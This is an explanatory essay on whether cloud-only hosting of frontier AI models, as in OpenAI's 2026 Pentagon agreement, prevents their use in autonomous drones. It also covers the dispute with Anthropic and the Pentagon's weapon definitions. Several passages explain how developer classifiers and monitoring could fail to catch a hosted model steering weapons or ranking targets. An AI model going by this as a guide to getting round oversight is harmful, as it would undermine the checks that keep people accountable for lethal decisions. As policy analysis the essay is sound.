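# Cloud-only deployment of frontier AI models as a limit on their use in drones and other autonomous platforms

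## What cloud, edge and autonomous mean

Some developers of artificial intelligence argue that if a model stays in the data centre, it cannot be the brain of a weapon. The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models run on racks of specialised chips, and most people reach them over a network without ever having the model on a machine of their own. A drone that has to find and strike a target by itself cannot count on a network in wartime, so the argument goes, and therefore needs its model on board. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave this as one reason, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), why the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department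 of War since September 2025.)

People use some of the argument's key terms loosely. Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs only in data centres and users reach it over a network. The edge is computing at or near the place of use, from a server in an army truck to a chip inside a drone. On-board computing is edge computing inside the drone, vehicle or robot itself. "Autonomous" is the most troublesome term because it has two meanings, and in some of the most important cases only one of them applies.

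### Weights and inference

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. The computer turns the input into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into text, an image label or another kind of output. A language model repeats this series for each short piece of text it adds, so a long answer can take thousands of passes. The chips read the weights on every pass, so a copy of the weights has to be in the memory of the machine running inference, or of several machines wired closely together.

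Inference computes y = f(x, w), where x is the input, w the weights and y the output. A user of a hosted model supplies x and receives y, while the host keeps w. Every request passes through the host's machines, so the host can log it, refuse it, change the version of the model that answers it, or close the user's account. The host can also run a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or outputs and can flag or block them.

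Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it offline, as often as they like, without the host's cooperation. The developer ordinarily can't see this use or stop it. The holder can also train the model further to change how it behaves. Cancelling a contract ends a customer's access to a hosted model at once, but the developer can't recall a copy of the weights, which stays on the customer's disk until the customer deletes it.

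A developer's safety stack is the set of trained refusals, filters and monitoring it uses with its model. The refusals are part of the weights, so they are present wherever the model runs, though retraining can remove them. The filters and monitoring are separate programs that work only where somebody runs them.

Holding weights is partly a matter of degree. A developer can put encrypted weights on a customer's hardware, where the chips decrypt them only while the model is running. The customer then has the weights on site but cannot easily copy or alter them. A contract can also forbid copying that the hardware would allow. So it helps to distinguish whose machine stores the weights from who can access them.

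### Where a model can run

A model can be hosted in several places, ordered here roughly from the developer's premises to the weapon itself. Each entry describes the usual arrangement, but particular contracts can differ.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | What network the user needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own servers | The developer alone | The internet or a private line |
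| A commercial cloud | Usually the developer, on machines that a cloud company owns; sometimes the cloud company, under licence | The internet or a private line |
| A government cloud region: data centres that a cloud company sets apart for public bodies | The developer or the cloud company, under tighter rules on staff and location | The internet or a government network |
| An isolated classified cloud: data centres with no connection to the public internet, which the government has approved for secret work | A copy sits inside the enclosure, on machines that a cloud company or the government runs; the developer reaches it only through people with security clearance | The classified network |
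| The customer's own machines | The customer, as far as encryption and contract allow | The customer's internal network |
| A field server on a truck or ship | The military unit that runs the server | A local radio or cable link, with no long-distance connection |
| A computer on board | Whoever has the vehicle, which may include an enemy who recovers it | None |

Further down the table, the developer has less control over the weights and the network gets shorter, but the two changes happen at different steps. Someone other than the developer may hold the weights in the classified cloud or on the customer's own machines, but users still need a network to reach them. The field server is the first row that needs no long-distance connection, and only a model on board the platform needs no connection at all. A promise of cloud-only deployment therefore rules out the last two rows but doesn't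 specify which of the others applies. A developer that serves a model from its own building has far more control over it than one whose model runs on the customer's computers, though in both cases the model is in a data centre.

"Network" in the table can mean a classified network as well as the internet. Users cannot reach a classified cloud from the public internet, but they can reach it from any terminal on the classified network, which may extend by satellite to a ship or a forward base. A field server is edge computing, but a drone that takes instructions from one in a truck a few kilometres away still needs a link to it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the edge as the model running "within the weapon itself", which covers the last row of the table but not the row above it.

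By 2025, a frontier model was already running outside the public cloud, on a supercomputer in New Mexico. In January of that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI said that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment, and that researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share the machine. Venado then moved to a classified network, and in late August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on the supercomputer's Nvidia chips.

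Venado, which ranked as the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer at the time, is not an edge device. It also belongs to the laboratory rather than OpenAI. Because inference runs on the laboratory's chips, a copy of the weights must be inside the laboratory, whatever the parties have agreed about who may access it. The case falls between the classified cloud and the customer's own machines, and it shows that a model running in a data centre is not necessarily under its developer's control.

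### How the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon

No definition of an autonomous weapon is generally accepted. The most important one for American contracts is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can watch and override but which need no further input to attack.

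A semi-autonomous weapon system differs from an autonomous one in that it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself through the final approach.

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, gave two examples in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In the first, a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a radar-homing missile. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, and nobody can intervene after launch. The directive still treats such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that the pilot's procedures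 make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The second example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before it strikes, with an image classifier trained to recognise Russian tanks. It examines one object after another until it finds a tank. Under the directive, this weapon is autonomous because the operator has chosen only a type of target and not a specific target group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks".

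The distinction is harder to apply in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against one tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a target that a person selected.

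The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so the same hardware can fit both definitions. For example, Just Security describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to strike. The directive bans neither class of weapon, though it requires senior officials to review most autonomous ones and holds both to a standard of human judgement.

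The current text took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a version from November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that it revised the older policy without radically changing it. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the policy and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but there appears to have been no news report of a new text by early October. The 2023 definitions are therefore probably still in force, though the Pentagon's own list of directives would be stronger evidence.

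The directive's definitions of weapon classes may keep some force even after an update. OpenAI published contract language that cites the directive by its 2023 date, and it takes this to mean that later policy changes will not loosen the contract's terms. The military's separate doctrine on how commanders choose targets changed in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

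### Independent of a person, or independent of a link

The directive's definition concerns independence from a human operator. Engineers and journalists often use "autonomous" to mean that a drone keeps working when it loses its link, the communication path between a platform and the computers or people that direct it. Many weapons are independent in both senses, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can fly where jamming has cut off radio control. According to Just Security, it can reportedly also find, select and attack targets without an operator. A weapon like this must do all its computing on board, so it could not use a model that runs only in a data centre.

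Horowitz goes further and connects the two senses. He told Schneider that, on the Pentagon's definition, a system without continuous human oversight has no access to the cloud, so a model that works only through the cloud is "almost by definition" unable to power an autonomous weapon. He is an authority on the directive, but its published wording does not support that conclusion. It does not mention data links. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous even though the supervisor needs some connection to the weapon in order to override it. The Department of Defense also provides for "networked defense" by autonomous weapons located away from the installation they protect. Horowitz's other remark, that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links, better supports his view, but it is a claim about war and engineering that one could dispute while accepting the definition.

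An ordinary remotely piloted drone depends on an operator and a communications link, because a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. The directive calls this a remotely operated platform, and Human Rights Watch counts armed ones as semi-autonomous weapons. The argument about cloud hosting hardly applies here, since there is no autonomous weapon to keep the model out of.

A drone that homes in by itself on a target that a person chose is harder to classify. The Bumblebee, which companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine, can carry out the rest of an attack independently once a human has selected the target, according to Transformer. Horowitz described Ukrainian drones that do the same when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. A distant model can't help over that stretch, so whatever steers the drone has to be on board. Under the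 directive, the weapon is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. It would count as autonomous if it lost that target and went looking for another of the same type.

Suppose a person switches on a drone and walks away. The drone sends its camera images to a model in a data centre, the model chooses a target, and the drone strikes when the model's instruction arrives. The drone depends completely on its link to the model, but not on a human operator. If the "weapon system" includes the model, the system selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so it is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense even though the model runs in the cloud.

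If the weapon system is only the aircraft, which selects no targets, then the drone fits neither class. It does not select its own targets, as an autonomous weapon would, and no operator has selected them, as the semi-autonomous class requires. Just Security raises a related concern that autonomy in future systems may lie more in a mesh of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which would make definitions that focus on the weapon harder to apply.

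The two senses therefore support opposite conclusions. The homing drone needs an on-board computer but is not officially an autonomous weapon. A drone controlled by a distant model plausibly is one, and nothing in the Pentagon's definition requires the model to be on board. If cloud-only hosting rules out such a drone, the reason must be that the link can't carry images to the data centre and instructions back quickly and reliably enough for the drone to hit a target.

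## The case that cloud-only hosting keeps a model out of autonomous weapons

OpenAI's hosting argument came out of a contract dispute in early 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon had signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon then sought to widen these deals and asked to put the models to "all lawful uses". Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) explained that a developer that accepted this phrase could not add its own restrictions for either moral or technical reasons. By 11 February, the phrase was already a sticking point in the talks with Anthropic.

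Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons. Its stated reason for the weapons exception was partly that today's frontier models are not reliable enough and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. The Pentagon replied that a contractor can't dictate how the military uses its tools, but it offered terms that included some of Anthropic's wording. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it saw a need, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected what the department called its "best and final offer", ExecutiveGov reported.

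The deadline, 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February 2026, passed without an agreement. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a step Bloomberg described as unprecedented against an American company. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal with the Pentagon. Thezvi's newsletter post *A Tale of Three Contracts* says OpenAI had begun negotiating it only that Wednesday. Altman later admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed", according to Ha's *OpenAI reveals more details about its agreement with the Pentagon*. OpenAI had accepted the phrase that Anthropic refused, but it had negotiated the right to build technical safeguards, and Altman said its models would run only on cloud networks.

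On 28 February, OpenAI published the post that contains its hosting argument. The post listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also quoted some of the contract and answered a list of questions. On 2 March, OpenAI added contract language on the surveillance of Americans and an assurance that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services. The additions did not concern weapons or hosting.

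Caitlin Kalinowski, who had built up OpenAI's robotics organisation, resigned in early March (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the same month, but a federal judge overturned the decision in August. OpenAI has publicly kept to its red lines. The principles it published on 8 July again rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

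### The argument and its premises

OpenAI made the argument in one sentence of its FAQ, in reply to Anthropic's worry about fully autonomous weapons. "The cloud deployment surface covered in our contract," it wrote, "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment." Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs its model at the edge.
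2. The agreement covers only cloud deployment.
3. Therefore, the models that OpenAI provides under the agreement cannot power fully autonomous weapons.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it does not cover weapons for which a person picks the target, or OpenAI's other defence work. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was part of a team, led by Applied Intuition, in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The team planned to use OpenAI's models to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this was in keeping with its usage policies, which may well be right, but a hosting term in a different agreement presumably does not apply to the drone work.

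Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from OpenAI's own statements. In its post, the cloud and the edge are mentioned only in the company's description of the deployment, not in the contract language. In March, The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told one person on X that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". The Intercept later sued for the documents and obtained an amended contract dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight".

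Even so, the two sides very likely agreed on some such limit. The Decoder, citing the news site Axios, reported it at the time, and so did thezvi, who is otherwise critical of how OpenAI presented the deal. But thezvi describes the term slightly differently, as an agreement that any deployments for weapons would be in the cloud and not at the edge. That version would restrict where the military can use a model for weapons but allow some weapons work in the cloud.

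The first premise matters more, and OpenAI gave no engineering argument for it. Its post also states the premise in two ways. In one passage, OpenAI described edge devices as a place where "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons", which means only that edge deployment would open a route to such weapons. In the FAQ, it claimed that these weapons would *require* edge deployment. The argument depends on the FAQ's version, because if the edge were only the easiest route, closing it would leave the harder ones open.

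The post does not define "fully autonomous" either. If the phrase means able to operate without a link, the first premise is true almost by definition. If it has the Pentagon's meaning, the premise is a claim about engineering and tactics that could be false.

### Why hosting might hold where a promise would not

The best case for the first premise is that armed forces want autonomous weapons because such weapons can work without a radio link. An enemy can jam a drone's radio, and hills or distance can block the signal. A drone that needs a distant computer to choose its next move is then useless, perhaps just as it reaches its target.

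If a drone's link can carry video to a data centre and bring instructions back, a human pilot could probably use it too, which removes much of the reason for replacing the pilot. A hosted model is therefore available mainly when the military least needs autonomy. I think this argument is good for a single drone but weaker for a large swarm.

A data centre could process hundreds of video feeds, too many for one operator to watch, and a model may also react faster than a person.

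Existing weapons such as Russia's V2U seem to fit the premise that autonomous weapons need on-board computing. The Intercept also cites a *New York Times* report from August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips, which would be another example if the chips were inside the drones. These cases are evidence that designers prefer on-board computing, but they don't establish that it is necessary.

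Hosting also lets the developer keep monitoring the model after a customer starts using it. OpenAI expects its set-up to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. A military team building a targeting system on a hosted model, for example, would have to test it on many images before trusting it in combat, and every test would send a request to the host's machines. Even if each request looked harmless, OpenAI would have many chances to notice the pattern. It could then tighten its classifiers or end the service. This assumes OpenAI can see the requests, which is less certain in a classified cloud than in its own data centre.

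Bloomberg similarly noted that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems, but are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. The possibility of a cut-off might also deter the military from building a weapon that depends on the cloud. Hegseth wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", and someone with that view has good reason to avoid a weapon that stops working when a supplier objects. But ending a service can be slow. Hegseth allowed six months for moving Anthropic's work to another provider, and a developer that wanted to withdraw during a war would probably face heavy pressure to wait.

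The last advantage is that a physical arrangement is harder to reinterpret than a contract. Mulligan similarly argued that architecture matters more than contract language. For example, according to thezvi, the Pentagon proposed in its negotiations with Anthropic to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system, but added the words "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought these words would let the department escape the promise whenever it judged oversight inappropriate.

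Critics raised the same kind of objection to OpenAI's surveillance terms. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, imagined an "evil" Pentagon lawyer getting round them by arguing that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in intelligence law, so that analysing location data bought from a broker does not count. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can check his interpretation against the published wording. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the Pentagon policies cited in the contract could change. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent this, which OpenAI disputes.

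The Pentagon can reinterpret a contract clause by itself and in private, but a new reading would not put a model on a drone. Somebody would have to copy the weights, fit them to the drone's hardware and get them running, and the Pentagon would ordinarily need OpenAI's help, or at least access to the weights, to do that. This seems to be the most persuasive part of OpenAI's case. But lawyers can also argue about the words "cloud" and "edge", and the two parties can always agree to change their contract, which they added to within days of signing it.

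### "Cannot happen" and "harder to do"

In its FAQ, OpenAI said the deal would not enable the Pentagon to use its models to power autonomous weapons, adding that "we are confident that this cannot happen". A weaker claim is that cloud-only hosting makes such a use harder to carry out and easier to notice.

A single workable design for a weapon that gets its decisions from a data centre would refute the strong claim, at least as far as that claim depends on hosting. The weaker claim could still hold, because the design might be clumsy, easy to jam and visible to the host. But assessing the weaker claim requires knowing how much harder cloud-only hosting makes it to use the model in a weapon, and compared with what alternative. A cloud-only term is a large improvement on handing over the weights, but no improvement if the developer would never have handed them over.

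Most of the arguments for cloud-only hosting support only the weaker claim that it limits a model's use in autonomous weapons without ruling it out. Jamming makes a remotely directed weapon unreliable, which is a good reason not to build one, but building one is still possible. Monitoring helps catch forbidden uses, but there would be little need to monitor for autonomous weapons if hosting had already ruled them out.

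OpenAI bases its claim that use in autonomous weapons "cannot happen" on cloud-only hosting, its safety stack, the contract language, and existing law and policy, with its own security-cleared staff as additional assurance. It gives the same reasons, except cloud-only deployment, in its answer on mass surveillance. The omission makes sense because a data centre is a suitable place to analyse people's data. Cloud-only hosting is supposed to help prevent use in weapons because a weapon has to operate outside the data centre. In its reply to Anthropic, however, OpenAI gave hosting as the main reason its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, and described the safety stack and its experts as "additional" safeguards.

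Several safeguards are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Hosting and contract language probably do, since a new legal interpretation could weaken the contract without extending a drone's radio range. The safety stack is less independent of hosting, because OpenAI would lose most of it along with the hosting limit if the weights moved to a drone. This is a reason to want a cloud-only term even if cloud-only hosting doesn't by itself keep a model out of autonomous weapons.

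OpenAI also claimed that its red lines are more enforceable than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. It credited the cloud-only limit, its control of the safety stack and the involvement of its staff. Thezvi disputes much of this. He says Anthropic already had classifiers and engineers in place for Claude Gov, its model for classified networks, though he doesn't know whether its contract guaranteed them. But he accepts that earlier agreements lacked a written limit on edge deployment.

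OpenAI's red line against using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons is broader than the hosting argument, which is about "powering" fully autonomous ones. A model that sent a drone its targets from a data centre would arguably be directing the weapon. The hosting argument rules this out only if no such weapon could work over a remote connection.

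## The case that cloud and edge cannot be kept apart

Anthropic reportedly considered a cloud-only limit before OpenAI accepted one. Ross Andersen's Atlantic article *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports that someone suggested during the talks that the Pentagon could settle the dispute over autonomous weapons by promising to keep Anthropic's AI in the cloud and out of the weapons. The models might pull together intelligence before an operation, but they would not decide to kill. Anthropic turned the idea down because, in Andersen's paraphrase, the boundary between cloud and edge in modern military systems is "less a wall and more of a gradient".

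This account comes from one unnamed person, whom The Atlantic described as familiar with the negotiations, and it leaves out who made the suggestion. Anthropic's spokesperson referred Andersen to the company's statement about Hegseth's remarks, and the Pentagon did not respond. Later versions, such as The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, repeat the same source's account, so they don't confirm it. Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary in the Trump administration, gave it some indirect support when he called the deals with OpenAI and xAI a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected" (Field, 2026, *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, The Verge). But Lewin was describing a package of safety mechanisms, which may or may not have included a limit on hosting.

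Anthropic's own words would be better evidence. Emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, became public at the end of June in one of the company's lawsuits. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that Amodei held to the same two limits throughout. This is consistent with the account of a rejected compromise but does not confirm it.

The Atlantic reported that on the last day the Pentagon agreed to remove the words "as appropriate" from its pledges, and that the deal then collapsed over the Pentagon's wish to analyse bulk data on Americans. Hosting therefore probably didn't end the talks. The account is evidence that Anthropic had a low opinion of a cloud-only term, but not that it gave up a contract because of one.

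Critics of OpenAI's deal made two further arguments in the same few days, one about remote piloting and one about the decisions that come before a strike. These two and the gradient argument are objections to different parts of OpenAI's reasoning, though people often treat them as one.

### Drones that stay connected

The gradient argument is based on how armed forces now connect their equipment. Commanders can coordinate drones through mesh networks, in which devices relay messages for one another, and these networks can include cloud data centres. Engineers design the drones to survive on their own, but The Atlantic reported Anthropic's view that the military will always want to keep them connected to the most powerful models, because a better connection makes the machine more intelligent. The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's programme for buying commercial cloud services,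 is also partly meant to bring computing closer to the fight, according to Hvylya's *A gradient not a wall*, a summary of Andersen's article.

If this is right, OpenAI was wrong to assume that cloud and edge are separate and that a model kept in one therefore stays out of the other. Both premises of its argument depend on that separation.

The movement of computers is the easier problem to fix. If a cloud company runs a server in a shipping container near the front, lawyers could disagree over whether it is cloud because of who runs it or edge because of where it is. A contract could settle the matter by naming the permitted data centres. The gradient also has one sharp boundary, since a drone's own computer either stores the model's weights or it doesn't.

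A drone that uses a hosted model could still fight after losing its link to the data centre. OpenAI's defenders can reply that a weapon which needs the cloud will stop working when the link is cut, but this assumes that the hosted model is the weapon's only source of decisions. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that often use a small vision model on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer for split-second judgements, such as whether an object is a target, and leave the rest to the cloud. A drone could similarly use a hosted model while connected and fall back on a smaller model when the link failed, though its decisions would then be worse. If the hosted model picked targets without a person, the weapon would be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense while it was connected.

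Links get cut, which limits how much a hosted model can do for a weapon but doesn't show that it can do nothing. How much it can do depends on how often links hold in combat, how much data they carry and how long an answer takes to come back. The reply doesn't include those figures, and neither does the gradient argument as reported. The gradient argument's claim about what the military will "always" want is a prediction, and commanders also have reasons to want less connection, since a drone's transmissions can reveal where it is.

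### A pilot in the data centre

The simplest objection to OpenAI's first premise is that people already fly drones remotely. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that an AI in the cloud could steer an autonomous weapon the same way, so the model would not have to run at the edge.

If a hosted model took the remote pilot's place, the link would carry roughly the same traffic as before. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that a fully autonomous weapon *requires* edge deployment. It also assumes less than the gradient argument. It holds even if a single connection is all that joins the cloud to the battlefield, and even if commanders don't prefer the arrangement.

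The comparison shows that a link can be good enough for a human pilot, but not that a frontier model could do the pilot's job, which involves making sense of moving video and responding in time. The anonymous post acknowledges that its writers are not experts on autonomous weapons. They consulted a specialist in national security law, whose knowledge is more relevant to the contract than to whether a model can fly a drone.

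They also proposed asking OpenAI whether its definition of fully autonomous weapons includes drones that AI systems in the cloud operate remotely. If it doesn't, the first premise holds only because the definition leaves out the case that worries the critics. If it does, OpenAI needs an engineering reason why such a drone wouldn't work, or some other way to stop the Pentagon from using its models like this.

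The host could also monitor traffic. A steering loop would send it a steady stream of aerial images and receive a steady stream of instructions. That pattern is very different from summarising reports, and a classifier could plausibly detect it. This is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker claim that hosting makes such a use easier to notice and stop.

The host would need to be able to see the requests, which depends on who runs the classified cloud, and would need the right to refuse them. A source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies told Field that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government had determined to be legal. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety stack. These statements would be hard to reconcile if the Pentagon decided that a remotely steered autonomous weapon was lawful. A guest post on Astral Codex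 Ten said that the only OpenAI safeguard that might work was a right to block some lawful uses. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, had suggested that the company had such a right, but the post called it strange that OpenAI had neither stressed this nor published the clause that guaranteed it.

### Decisions made before the strike

The military calls the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". Field's source argued that even if a local machine carries out most decisions to kill, most of the earlier decisions involve running powerful algorithms in the cloud. OpenAI's model might then have no part in firing the weapon but, as Field put it, "could very well be powering everything leading up to that point".

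This objection is to OpenAI's unstated assumption that a model outside the weapon has no important part in the attack, so it would stand even if both of OpenAI's premises were true. A model that sifts surveillance reports and ranks possible targets may have more influence over who dies than the software that guides the drone on its final approach. The model could finish its analysis hours before take-off, so it would not need a live link during the strike, and jamming the drone would make no difference.

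Armed forces already use hosted models in operations. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude during the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, according to Scientific American. Special operations troops carried out the raid, so it is an example of a model supporting human troops, not of an autonomous weapon.

The natural reply to the argument is that a weapon is not autonomous if a person reviews the analysis and chooses the target. This is correct as a matter of definition. The Pentagon's directive lets even a semi-autonomous weapon find and rank targets for its operator, and it would be odd to apply a stricter rule to an analyst's software.

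But the reply assumes that a person reviews the analysis. A classifier checks the request and the model's answer, while the review happens later and elsewhere. Field's source said that classifiers therefore couldn't confirm whether a human had checked a decision to attack. Even if a person does review the analysis, that may be a weak safeguard. Schneider, introducing his interview with Horowitz, said the real risk was less killer drones than "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

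The contract language that OpenAI published does not clearly require a review either. It bars the use of OpenAI's technology to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the American government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, argued that "direct" is also open to interpretation. In her reading, which The Decoder summarised, OpenAI could accept its models being part of an autonomous weapon system as long as they didn't make the final decision.

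A hosted model can produce a list of targets for an officer, who checks the evidence and picks one. Software can also pass the same list straight to drones, which attack without anyone intervening. The first use is decision support, while the second plausibly counts as an autonomous weapon system, provided that the system includes the model. A cloud-only term permits both, because the model stays in the data centre either way. To rule out the second use, a contract would have to separately require that a person make a decision between the list and the strike.

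### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic's published objection to autonomous weapons is narrower than these arguments might suggest. The company released *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) on 26 February, the day before the deadline. The statement does not mention the cloud or the edge. It defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", and gives two reasons for refusing to power them: frontier AI systems were not reliable enough, and the guardrails needed to deploy such weapons with proper oversight did not exist.

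Neither reason depends on where the model runs. A model that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one makes the same mistake in a data centre as on a drone. A larger hosted model may make fewer mistakes than a small onboard one, but Amodei's complaint was about frontier models, which are the large ones. This probably explains why the reported compromise had little appeal. According to Hvylya, Andersen's source said "it didn't take much analysis" to discard it. The source added that if a model on a server in Virginia was making battlefield decisions, its location was ethically "a distinction without much difference".

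Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic also reportedly submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms.

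Anthropic also did not object to most of the work that comes before a strike. The same statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses of Claude that the company supported. If it were unacceptable for a model in a data centre to contribute to an attack in any way, much of this work would be unacceptable too. Anthropic can therefore use the upstream argument only against a process in which nobody makes a decision between the model's output and the strike.

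Shoker thought Amodei's stance was less principled than it looked, since it allowed for weapons without human oversight once the technology was reliable enough. She has a point about the reliability objection, which concerns the models of early 2026 and could stop applying as models improve. The objection also leaves open who decides when a model is ready. Field reported that Anthropic wanted the ban to last at least until Anthropic itself judged the technology ready, which is close to the veto that the Pentagon said no contractor could have.

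The oversight objection is more durable. Amodei wrote that without proper oversight nobody could rely on fully autonomous weapons to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten also argued for keeping people involved, because soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters, and leaders know they might. More accurate target recognition would not replace that check. Drones controlled by a model in a data centre would remove it just as drones with onboard models would, unless the company hosting the model was willing and able to refuse.

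## The case for judging the weapon instead of the hosting

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons because they are unreliable and lack oversight, and both objections apply to a model in a data centre as much as to one on a drone. Some people conclude more broadly that a weapon should be judged by what it does, how its makers tested it and who answers for its use, wherever its software runs. Pentagon officials and some scholars of military technology hold versions of this view. The officials mainly argue about who has the authority to set limits, while scholars such as Horowitz say more about what makes a weapon lawful and reliable.

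### Lawful use as the only limit

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that existing law already governs its operations. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, summarizes the Pentagon's view that a private company should not override its decision to use a system in ways that are lawful under domestic and international law. The disagreement was probably more about authority than about any planned weapon. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to get Anthropic to build autonomous weapons that ran on language models.

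The White House's June memorandum turned part of this position into policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum sets no rule about where a model runs.

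The best reason for this policy is that a supplier's rule can leave a force without a model it needs in combat. Suppose a ship's crew uses a hosted model to tell incoming drones from friendly aircraft, and the supplier's filter blocks a request because it looks like weapons targeting. The supplier probably can't see enough of the battle to make an exception in time. This is a good argument against letting a company cut off a system during an operation, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides accept before the sale, since the military can then plan around the limit and buy something else for the excluded work.

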